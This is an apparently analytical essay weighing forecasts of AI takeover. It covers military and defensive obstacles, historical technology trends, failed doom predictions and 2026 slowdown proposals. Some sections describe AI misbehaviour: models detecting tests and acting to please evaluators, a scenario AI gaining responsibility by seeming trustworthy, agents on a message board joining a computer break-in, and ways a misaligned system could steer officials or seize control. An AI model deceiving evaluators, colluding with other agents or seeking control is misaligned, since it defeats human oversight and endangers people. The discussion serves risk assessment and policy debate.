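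Steckler, who was responsible for about $400 million worth of military helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons, objects that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most military equipment is offline and needs people to operate it, and armed forces replace old equipment slowly. An AI would therefore have to take over weapons that the military had automated, build its own, or persuade or threaten commanders into standing down. Steckler thinks each of these would require so many unlikely events that the worst scenarios are improbable.

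Each obstacle along a route lowers the chance that the route works, but the routes are alternatives, so having several raises the chance that at least one works. As a made-up example, if three routes each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 27%. An AI might also need far less than a whole army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about people using AI to seize power, points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. But those coups had human leaders whom other soldiers could accept, and it's unclear whether troops would stand aside for an AI.

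A government could also step in long before any fighting. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) rates a seizure of power by an AI company's leader as relatively unlikely, mainly because the government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. That analysis assumes obedient AI, but a misaligned system inside a company would face the same government. The system would have a much better chance if officials already relied on it for information about what was happening.

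These objections are strongest against a visible takeover by 2030. They are weaker against an earlier loss of control, which could happen while humans still crewed every tank. To rule that out, a sceptic would have to argue that people would notice the danger and still be willing to act.

### Defenders with AI of their own

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though most diseases in that world have been cured by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest can put better air filters and sensors in buildings.

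Buterin's main example is a pandemic. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, rapid testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune defences by another factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, they would then infect 0.8 on average, and the outbreak would shrink. He expects software to favour defence in the long run, because developers with good AI will find the flaws before releasing a program. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI systems, loyal to them, that warn them of manipulation.

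Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, if they created a good chance that its attack would partly fail. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed, so better defences should make it wait. But it already waits in the scenario, and it gains power in the meantime. Deterrence would postpone a visible takeover without necessarily preventing the point of no return.

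Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security independently of the leading AI, that AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences by hacking, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. In AI 2027's race ending, most of these conditions fail early. Officials follow Agent-5's advice, and the strongest rival AI makes a deal with it against humans. A second AI may not side with the defenders, because developers who use similar training methods may produce similarly misaligned systems.

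Buterin says his arguments become more convincing the longer superintelligence takes, and that defence is unrealistic when one developer gets very far ahead. He doesn't claim that the defenders would be ready by 2027. How much defenders can rely on AI therefore depends on the speed of takeoff. In a nine-month takeoff, a company might train several new models before most buildings had new air filters. Over ten years, defenders would have time to install the filters and find out which of their AI systems they could trust.

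### Good behaviour so far

The simplest objection is that current models mostly do what people ask. Only about 1,200 of tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents joined the message board. But METR counted only agents that found the board, so that share is a poor measure of how many would have cheated. When activity on the board peaked on 11 July, the vast majority of agents using it were taking part in the attack.

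Christiano replies that models can detect when they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want. Good test results may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will act afterwards. Agent-4 is the extreme case, because it gains responsibility by looking trustworthy. But if good and bad behaviour both counted as signs of danger, no observation could count against the theory. Good behaviour should lower the estimated risk to the extent that a misaligned system would probably have behaved worse.

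By that standard, the behaviour of today's models is fairly good evidence about them. The Hugging Face agents left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, which would be unlikely if they could reliably hide their aims. Behaviour becomes weaker evidence as models get better at judging what evaluators are looking for, and in a fast takeoff, the record of earlier models could go out of date within months.

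Counting incidents doesn't solve this problem. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens across all the major AI companies and wants companies to investigate what motives led to the most serious ones and what training produced those motives. A motive that ends with the task, such as passing a test, can still cause serious harm, but one that persisted across tasks and into the design of the next model would be much closer to what both takeover scenarios require.

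## What the history of technology says about extending trends

The argument for a rapid takeover assumes that AI will keep improving at roughly its recent rate. METR's time-horizon data cover only about seven years, which is too short to show how long such a trend usually lasts. Researchers have tested the same kind of extrapolation on older technologies, some with decades of data.

### How well simple extrapolation has worked

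Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the simplest method of extending a trend on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer. For each technology, they forecast costs from a past date by using only the previous six years of data and assuming that the average rate of change would continue. They repeated this for every possible date, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with the actual costs.

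They modelled costs as a random walk with drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change. The noise never washes out, because a surprise in one year shifts the starting point for every later year. A forecaster also has to estimate μ from limited data. If the estimate uses m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead grows in proportion to

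τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated surprises and the second from errors in estimating the rate. The second becomes larger than the first once the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

Good and bad years also tended to come in runs, which makes the errors larger. The table applies Farmer and Lafond's formula, corrected for these runs, to the case of a forecaster with six years of data on transistors. Transistor prices fell by about 39% a year over the 38 years on record.

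| Years ahead | Expected fall in price | Typical error | The same error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 6 months |
| 5 | 12 times | 2.6 times | 2 years |
| 10 | 150 times | 5.5 times | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 22,000 times | 23 times | 6 years |

Prices were falling so fast that a forecast could be wrong about the price by a factor of 23 and still get the date right to within about six years. Solar panels got cheaper by only about 10% a year, so even a five-year forecast for them would typically miss the date by six years.

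Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. If AI time horizons followed the same pattern, the projection that put a working-year horizon 32 months after Claude Opus 4.6 would typically be off by one to two years. The comparison is rough because horizons measure ability rather than cost and have grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved.

The forecasts' actual errors grew with time about as the formula predicted. Forecasts of up to 11 years had no significant bias, but over longer periods progress was slightly slower than forecast. Some trends broke, though not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start would not have known which ones to drop, so the test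 somewhat favours trends that lasted.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) had earlier compared how well six formulas predicted the costs of 62 technologies, many of them the same ones. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that costs fall exponentially with time, and Wright's law that they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's close behind. The researchers measured forecast error as the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost, which grew by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecast. A more flexible formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers removed it from the comparison.

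The two laws did almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially too, which makes their forecasts nearly identical. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Their forecasts would diverge if production stopped growing, because Moore's law would predict continued progress while Wright's would predict a slowdown. The closest equivalent for AI is a slowdown in spending and computing power, which might come around 2028. Production rarely fell much in Nagy and colleagues' data, so these records are a poor guide to what would happen after such a slowdown.

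### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, searched for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year jump.

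Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a century. Many of these trends were too short or noisy for a jump to mean much. Only 12 had a century-size jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend, and ten events caused all of those jumps. Twelve of 38, about a third, is an upper bound, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about four would pass the stricter test, though it said even that might be too many. In AI Impacts' data, the average trend had one clear century-size jump per thousand years, which implies about a half-percent chance of one in a given five-year period.

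New mechanisms caused some of the largest jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how explosives went from about half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Nobody could have predicted this by extending the trend for chemical explosives.

Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Someone who followed both speed and range could have predicted the jump. Automated AI research might have a similar threshold, if a company can't hand a whole project over to AI until it can do every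 step.

The two AI trends that AI Impacts studied were fairly smooth. Chess program ratings never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition performance when AlexNet, the neural network that began the current AI boom, appeared in 2012.

Jumps of this size are rare, but a fast takeoff would not need one. If AI made ten years of progress in a single year, AI Impacts would count it as a nine-year jump, which is below its threshold. A fast takeoff is more like a lasting change in the rate of progress, and those were more common. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, after a discovery in 1987, the highest known temperature for superconductivity began rising by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Progress in a mature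 technology can speed up too. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of the cost of reaching orbit, found signs of a larger drop in cost per doubling of the total mass launched since about 2010.

### Trends that stopped

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. For much of that time, processors' clock speed, the number of basic steps they take each second, also rose. It increased roughly a hundredfold between 1990 and 2003, to about three billion, but only about doubled over the next twenty years.

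Heat stopped the rise in processor clock speeds. As engineers made transistors smaller, they also lowered the voltage, so a chip of a given size used about the same power even as it ran faster. In the early 2000s they could not lower the voltage much further, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Faster chips would have produced more heat than ordinary cooling could remove. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them to build several processors on each chip, so computers continued to improve at work that can be split among processors.

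Extending the trend in clock speed in 2003 would have produced a badly wrong forecast, but extending the trend in the number of transistors would have worked well. Trends in broad measures are more likely to continue because engineers can switch to another method when one stalls. AI developers did something similar when they turned to reasoning models. This is a reason to trust the trend in a capability index more than the trend in any one way of improving models, but only while developers have other methods to switch to.

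Aircraft speed records stopped rising for different reasons. The record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour each year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, began a period of much faster growth. The last entry in AI Impacts' series is from 1976, when an American spy plane, the SR-71, set a record for jets that still stands. At about three times the speed of sound, air heats an aircraft so much that ordinary aluminium weakens, and fuel costs are enormous. Missiles and satellites had taken over much of the military work that needed such speed, and few passengers would pay for it. Engineers could have built faster craft, as rockets show, but each gain in speed cost more and was worth less to buyers. Buyers still want more capable AI, so AI progress looks less likely to end this way for now.

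Ship size once followed a trend that pointed towards infinity, like the hyperbola that Epoch AI tested on AI progress. According to Grace, the curve for the Royal Navy's largest ships would have become infinite in the late 1860s. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It never filled its holds, lost money for years and was too big for any American dry dock. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The curve fit past ship sizes well but didn't account for the demand for cargo or the size of docks.

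### The gap between invention and use

An invention can also improve quickly and still take decades to have much effect. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Public power stations opened in New York and London in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and the large productivity gains came in the following decade.

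A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Owners gained little by just replacing the engine with an electric motor, and much more by giving every machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this often required a new building, and few owners would scrap a factory that still made money.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path. They separate invention, which produces new methods such as language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and adoption, when people and businesses decide to use them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, so they reject a fast takeoff and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call this their median outcome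 and don't attach probabilities to it.

Forecasters can mistake an AI system's skill at one task for the ability to replace the people who do it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists could. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) says the forecast failed because radiologists do much more than interpret images.

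*AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, from Kokotajlo's group at AI Futures, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict limits. The comparison with electricity is weakest for AI research, because an AI company can use its own models without waiting for customers to adopt them. Electric motors took about two decades to go from 5% to half of factory power. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI did on its own rose from 1% to 26% in about five months of 2026. These figures cover only one company and one kind of work, but the speed-up in AI progress depends on that kind of work.

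Slow adoption matters more for what happens after AI research speeds up. If armies, factories and governments take decades to hand important work to AI, a misaligned system would have fewer means of taking control. A forecaster could therefore expect AI research to accelerate quickly and still argue from the history of electrification that a takeover would take longer than *AI 2027* suggests.

### Two earlier accelerations

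The historical case for abrupt change comes from much longer records. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth described the data well:

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
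| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Another speed-up of the same size would make the economy double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson saw the data as weak evidence that growth this fast could begin within a century.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. His doubling time for industry is much shorter than that of today's economy, which is roughly twenty years. Using twenty years makes the change from farming to industry a 45-fold speed-up and gives the next mode a doubling time of one to five months, which would still be far faster than anything people have experienced. But two transitions are a very small sample, and estimates of prehistoric output are little better than guesses.

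The Industrial Revolution was also slow for the people living through it. It took most of a century, which was long enough for several generations to adapt but short compared with the 909 years the farming economy took to double. If the next transition is as short relative to the current doubling time, it could take only a few years. This assumes that transitions shorten along with doubling times, which two cases can't establish.

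Hanson's history is better evidence that a new growth mode is possible than of when one would begin. An economist in 1700 who extended thousands of years of slow growth would have been completely wrong about the next two centuries. They also could not have predicted from the earlier figures when growth would speed up, and we have the same problem predicting a new growth mode now.

### Failed predictions of doom

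Critics of takeover forecasts often point instead to confident warnings of catastrophe that did not come true. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, notes that after the First World War a British prime minister and many others expected chemical weapons to wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Mueller also cites the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, goes back to 1014, when the Archbishop of York preached that the world was "nearing the end".

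How much a record of failed warnings should count depends on which warnings are included. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of a first success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). Eight failed warnings about new weapons and rival powers would leave a 10% chance for the next one, the same as the AI forecast that Mueller criticises. Adding a hundred sermons like the archbishop's would lower it to about 1%. But the archbishop expected divine punishment, and his mistake is little evidence about whether a machine could take control.

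The usual reply is that false alarms are weak evidence about a new mechanism. In 1939, the failure of earlier predictions about superweapons was a poor reason to doubt the atomic bomb, because physicists had just discovered fission and could test by calculation and experiment whether a chain reaction would work. Chemical weapons were also a new mechanism, however, and the predictions about them failed. Forecasters still need direct evidence that a mechanism works, though its novelty makes old failures less relevant. For AI takeover, they have measurements of faster research and cases of agents working together to break into computers, but no demonstration of a lasting motive to take power.

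Some of the feared disasters had a real chance of happening, and efforts to prevent them may have helped. The record of human extinction predictions can also contain only failures, because nobody would be left to note a correct one. That doesn't excuse warnings about wars that many people would have survived.

Mueller also complains that a 10% forecast is too safe, because if people are still here in ten years, those who made it can say they were 90% right. Any single probability forecast has this problem, but forecasters can be tested over many forecasts, since events they give a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. The same forecasters' predictions about AI capabilities can also be proved wrong much sooner.

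Sceptics also have a track record. The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted AI catastrophe since 2018, and in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) he treats the extinction ending of *AI 2027* as far-fetched. In an earlier exchange, Pinker argued in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that Pinker had doubted further large gains in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that much better models followed each time.

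If failed predictions count against people who expect disaster, they should also count against people who expected AI to stall. But failed predictions about AI's progress don't settle whether it will be disastrous, and vice versa. Pinker, for example, could have been wrong about how capable models would become and still be right that they won't exterminate anyone.

### Which past cases fit

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are mostly about the history of technological change, and less about the technology itself. People expect decades of adjustment if their reference class for AI is electricity, or a new rate of growth if it is farming and industry.

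Forecasters can use a different reference class for each part of the argument. Cost trends are a good starting point for predicting whether AI will keep improving over the next few years, because they include many measured cases. The speed-up from automated research has no close historical match. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and transistor trends stayed roughly exponential, which is some evidence against runaway growth from better tools. But people still did the essential research, so this history is much weaker evidence about what happens once the tools replace the researchers. Electrification is most useful for estimating how long a powerful system would take to gain control over the physical world. None of these histories helps much in predicting whether such a system would seek control, because electric motors and transistors have no goals.

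In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams considers how much a sceptic can reasonably claim. He describes three beliefs common among people who work on AI safety: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world very quickly. He is sympathetic to what he calls responsible scepticism, which means accepting that AI is improving rapidly and not assuming that progress is about to stall or that machines can't reproduce human abilities.

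Changes this large and fast almost never happen, so the starting probability should be low, but it can rise quickly with evidence. If a sceptic starts at 1% and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true, the probability rises to about 17%. Williams points to several surprises of this kind. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. A scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the following five years has held up well.

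Williams knows of no argument that decisively refutes the three beliefs. He thinks the strongest objections show at most that change will be slower, less even and less extreme than believers expect, not that it will go in a different direction. He concludes that society should take the possibility seriously even if sceptics are right about the timing.

But timing is a large part of any claim about a rapid takeover. Also, none of the three beliefs includes AI seizing control, so a sceptic could accept that all three point in the right direction and still doubt that a takeover would follow.

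## Governments and companies as a cause of trend breaks

Heat stopped the rise in processor speeds, and docks and demand limited the size of ships. People can also end a trend on purpose, for example when a company holds back a model or a government forbids the next one. Most short AI forecasts leave such decisions out.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Paul Christiano attached a similar condition when he told Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Forecasters can measure technical progress, but they have almost no data on what governments do when AI companies warn of disaster. A government deciding whether to act also needs a forecast of what would happen if it didn't.

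Assuming no slowdown can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives the SAR a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is then 48%, so reporting 60% without the condition overstates the forecast. Christiano's estimate of a 10% risk of a takeover within a year allows for some caution, and he thinks the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

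A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues used theirs to call for an industry-wide pause. If companies agreed to one, the SAR might not arrive in 2027, and the forecast would look like a false alarm even if it had been right about what would have happened without the pause. Measurements from before the slowdown can help in judging the forecast, which deserves more credit if progress had been on the predicted path until then.

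The same condition could excuse any failed forecast unless the forecaster defines "substantial" beforehand. Forecasts can also speed up AI development, since a government that expects a rival to build superintelligence next year has a reason to move faster.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An open letter from AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, a request OpenAI endorsed, but they didn't ask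 anyone to slow down yet.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow down now, both because AI was speeding up AI development and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

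Christiano argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed law would set a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The rule targets the feedback from automated research, and the company could still sell the model while it waits.

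Suppose a takeoff needs five generations of models, each of which takes two months to build. Without waits, that takes 10 months. A three-month wait between generations adds 12 months, for a total of 22. This total assumes that all work on the next model stops during each wait, which the proposal doesn't require. If people and older models continue at half speed, they finish a month and a half of work during each wait, and the total falls to 16 months.

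| Wait between generations | All work stops | Work continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 10 months |
| 14 days | 12 months | 11 months |
| 60 days | 18 months | 14 months |
| Three months | 22 months | 16 months |

Estimates from the AI Futures Project's model are smaller still. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the SAR by about two months. It would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions and generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

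Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short, because the waits would add up to only 12 weeks over six more generations. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. In Lifland's model, however, the postponement delays AI progress by only two or three days, because research continues. A forecaster could not reasonably blame a missed date on either measure.

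A longer lag between training a model and using it for AI research would have a larger effect. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months have passed since it finished training. This would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 appears in September and is designing its successor by November, so even a 90-day wait would have kept it from that work until December.

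### Limits on research compute

Regulators could instead limit the chips available for improving AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute for research into new capabilities and the rest for customers, safety research and other work. They roughly estimate that this cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it started in January 2027.

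In their example of an AI company without a cap, this research takes 64% of compute, so the cap would cut research compute by more than three quarters. By Greenblatt's formula, software would then improve about half as fast if research labour stayed the same. If the labour came entirely from AI running on the same chips, it would shrink too, and software would improve about a quarter as fast as before the cap. But a company whose total compute quadruples every year would regain its former research compute in about a year, even with the cap. A lasting slowdown would require a cap that tightened as companies grew.

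*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what happens if a company moves compute from serving customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. In the paper's baseline, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower, without delaying any capability. These numbers depend on an assumed rate at which safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

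*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on research compute, a progressive tax below that cap, and a limit on individual training runs. The tax would address harms that grow gradually, while the hard limits would guard against sudden ones.

All of these limits require checking how companies use their chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could evade almost any restriction, including a waiting period, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He wants companies to report their compute use regularly and outside auditors to verify the reports.

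### Licensing and the bills in Congress

Under a licensing system, a company must satisfy a regulator before it releases or uses a model. One version requires a safety case, an argument that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while under great pressure to approve the model. A refusal could also come too late, for example if thieves had already copied the company's methods.

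Three bills in Congress would introduce some form of regulator with power to block dangerous models. As of 4 December 2026, none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Main approach |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before a company releases an advanced model |
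| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and possible limits on the pace of development |

Of these proposals, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the speed of progress. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of research. This could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Act would also require models to be tested before companies use them internally, which matters because automated research happens before any public release.

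Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after the SAR arrives in the no-slowdown forecast. Only the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately. The bill has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. The White House, acting without Congress, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

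### Agreements between governments

In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops relying on Agent-4 and rebuilds its AI so that people can read its reasoning. The president makes other American companies sell OpenBrain most of their compute, which keeps the project ahead of China in the meantime. The plan works only because a few months are enough to make the AI safe.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what the group would like to happen. In this scenario, called "Plan A", superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the two governments agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. They use the decade to solve alignment and spread AI's power widely. AI still transforms society, and only 8% of Americans have paid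 jobs by the mid-2030s.

MIRI's "Plan S" is stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which might take decades. It acknowledges that the US would give up its technological lead and that inspections could leak sensitive information. Both plans require governments to cooperate for longer than most of today's leaders will be in office.

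Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence, far longer than the American lead over China. He recommends pausing AI research immediately, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then holding talks with China. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei also wants coordination with China but puts much more hope in domestic measures.

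### What could undo a slowdown

AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals. The Straits Times interprets the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone as a sign of investor pressure. A law would solve this problem within the US, but companies that agree on limits among themselves may face legal trouble.

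Rivals elsewhere are only months behind by some measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by about three months. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no government can recall one that turns out to be dangerous.

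If American companies slowed down, rivals three months behind might need more than three months to take the lead, because they may depend on American progress. Some train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation, and others could steal algorithms. *How to pace the US frontier* therefore argues that an American slowdown would slow China too. The size of this effect depends on how well Chinese companies can make their own discoveries, which is hard to judge while they have better models to copy.

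China also has fewer advanced chips. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If there were a similar gap between the leading companies' research compute, an American company under Larsen and Dean's cap would keep 23% of its research compute and still have about three times as much as its Chinese rival. The US could then slow down considerably before it lost its advantage in research compute. But a comparison of two sites is weak evidence about the total stock of chips in either country.

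Theft could remove the American advantage in models much faster. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. China would still need chips to run it, but wouldn't have to repeat the months or years of research that American companies did. This supports Christiano's view that security should come first, especially since a training method may fit in a document far smaller than a large model.

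AI progress can also speed up after a slowdown ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if governments lift it suddenly or companies evade it, and only if progress can then catch up with its old path. A company that kept buying chips during a one-year pause might be able to train a model four times as large as soon as the pause ended. Raising a cap gradually would reduce this risk.

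### Technologies that people have held back

Public opposition helped shrink the market for supersonic passenger flight. In 1964, the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for months to test how residents would react, and about a quarter said they could never learn to live with the sonic booms. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. Concorde flew mostly across the Atlantic until 2003, though high fuel costs would have limited its use even without the ban. The comparison with AI is weak, because everyone under the flight path noticed the harm immediately, and no country feared that faster airliners would let another country dominate it.

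Nuclear power is a closer match to AI, because a rare accident could do enormous damage and governments license each plant. In 1978, Austrians narrowly voted against starting a finished reactor, and it never produced electricity. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and stricter rules contributed, but orders had already collapsed as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. France kept building despite these halts elsewhere and soon got most of its electricity from reactors. With AI, it would be a much bigger problem if some countries continued after others stopped, since software built in one country can cause harm everywhere.

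The closest precedent for what the AI employees' letter proposes comes from biology. In 1974, leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss safety rules, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. Scientists stopped the experiments, and most of the work then resumed. But they were a small community, depended on public grants and had little money at stake. AI companies have investors, customers and foreign rivals, so a voluntary pause would be much harder to keep.

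*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that people shouldn't rule out extraordinary efforts once AI starts to transform the world, because strong political will has produced such efforts before. It also notes that advanced AI depends on huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Governments can control chips more easily than a biologist's test tubes. They have much less control over better algorithms, which could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

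### The case against slowing down

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Amodei to design it, because Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could preserve that lead.

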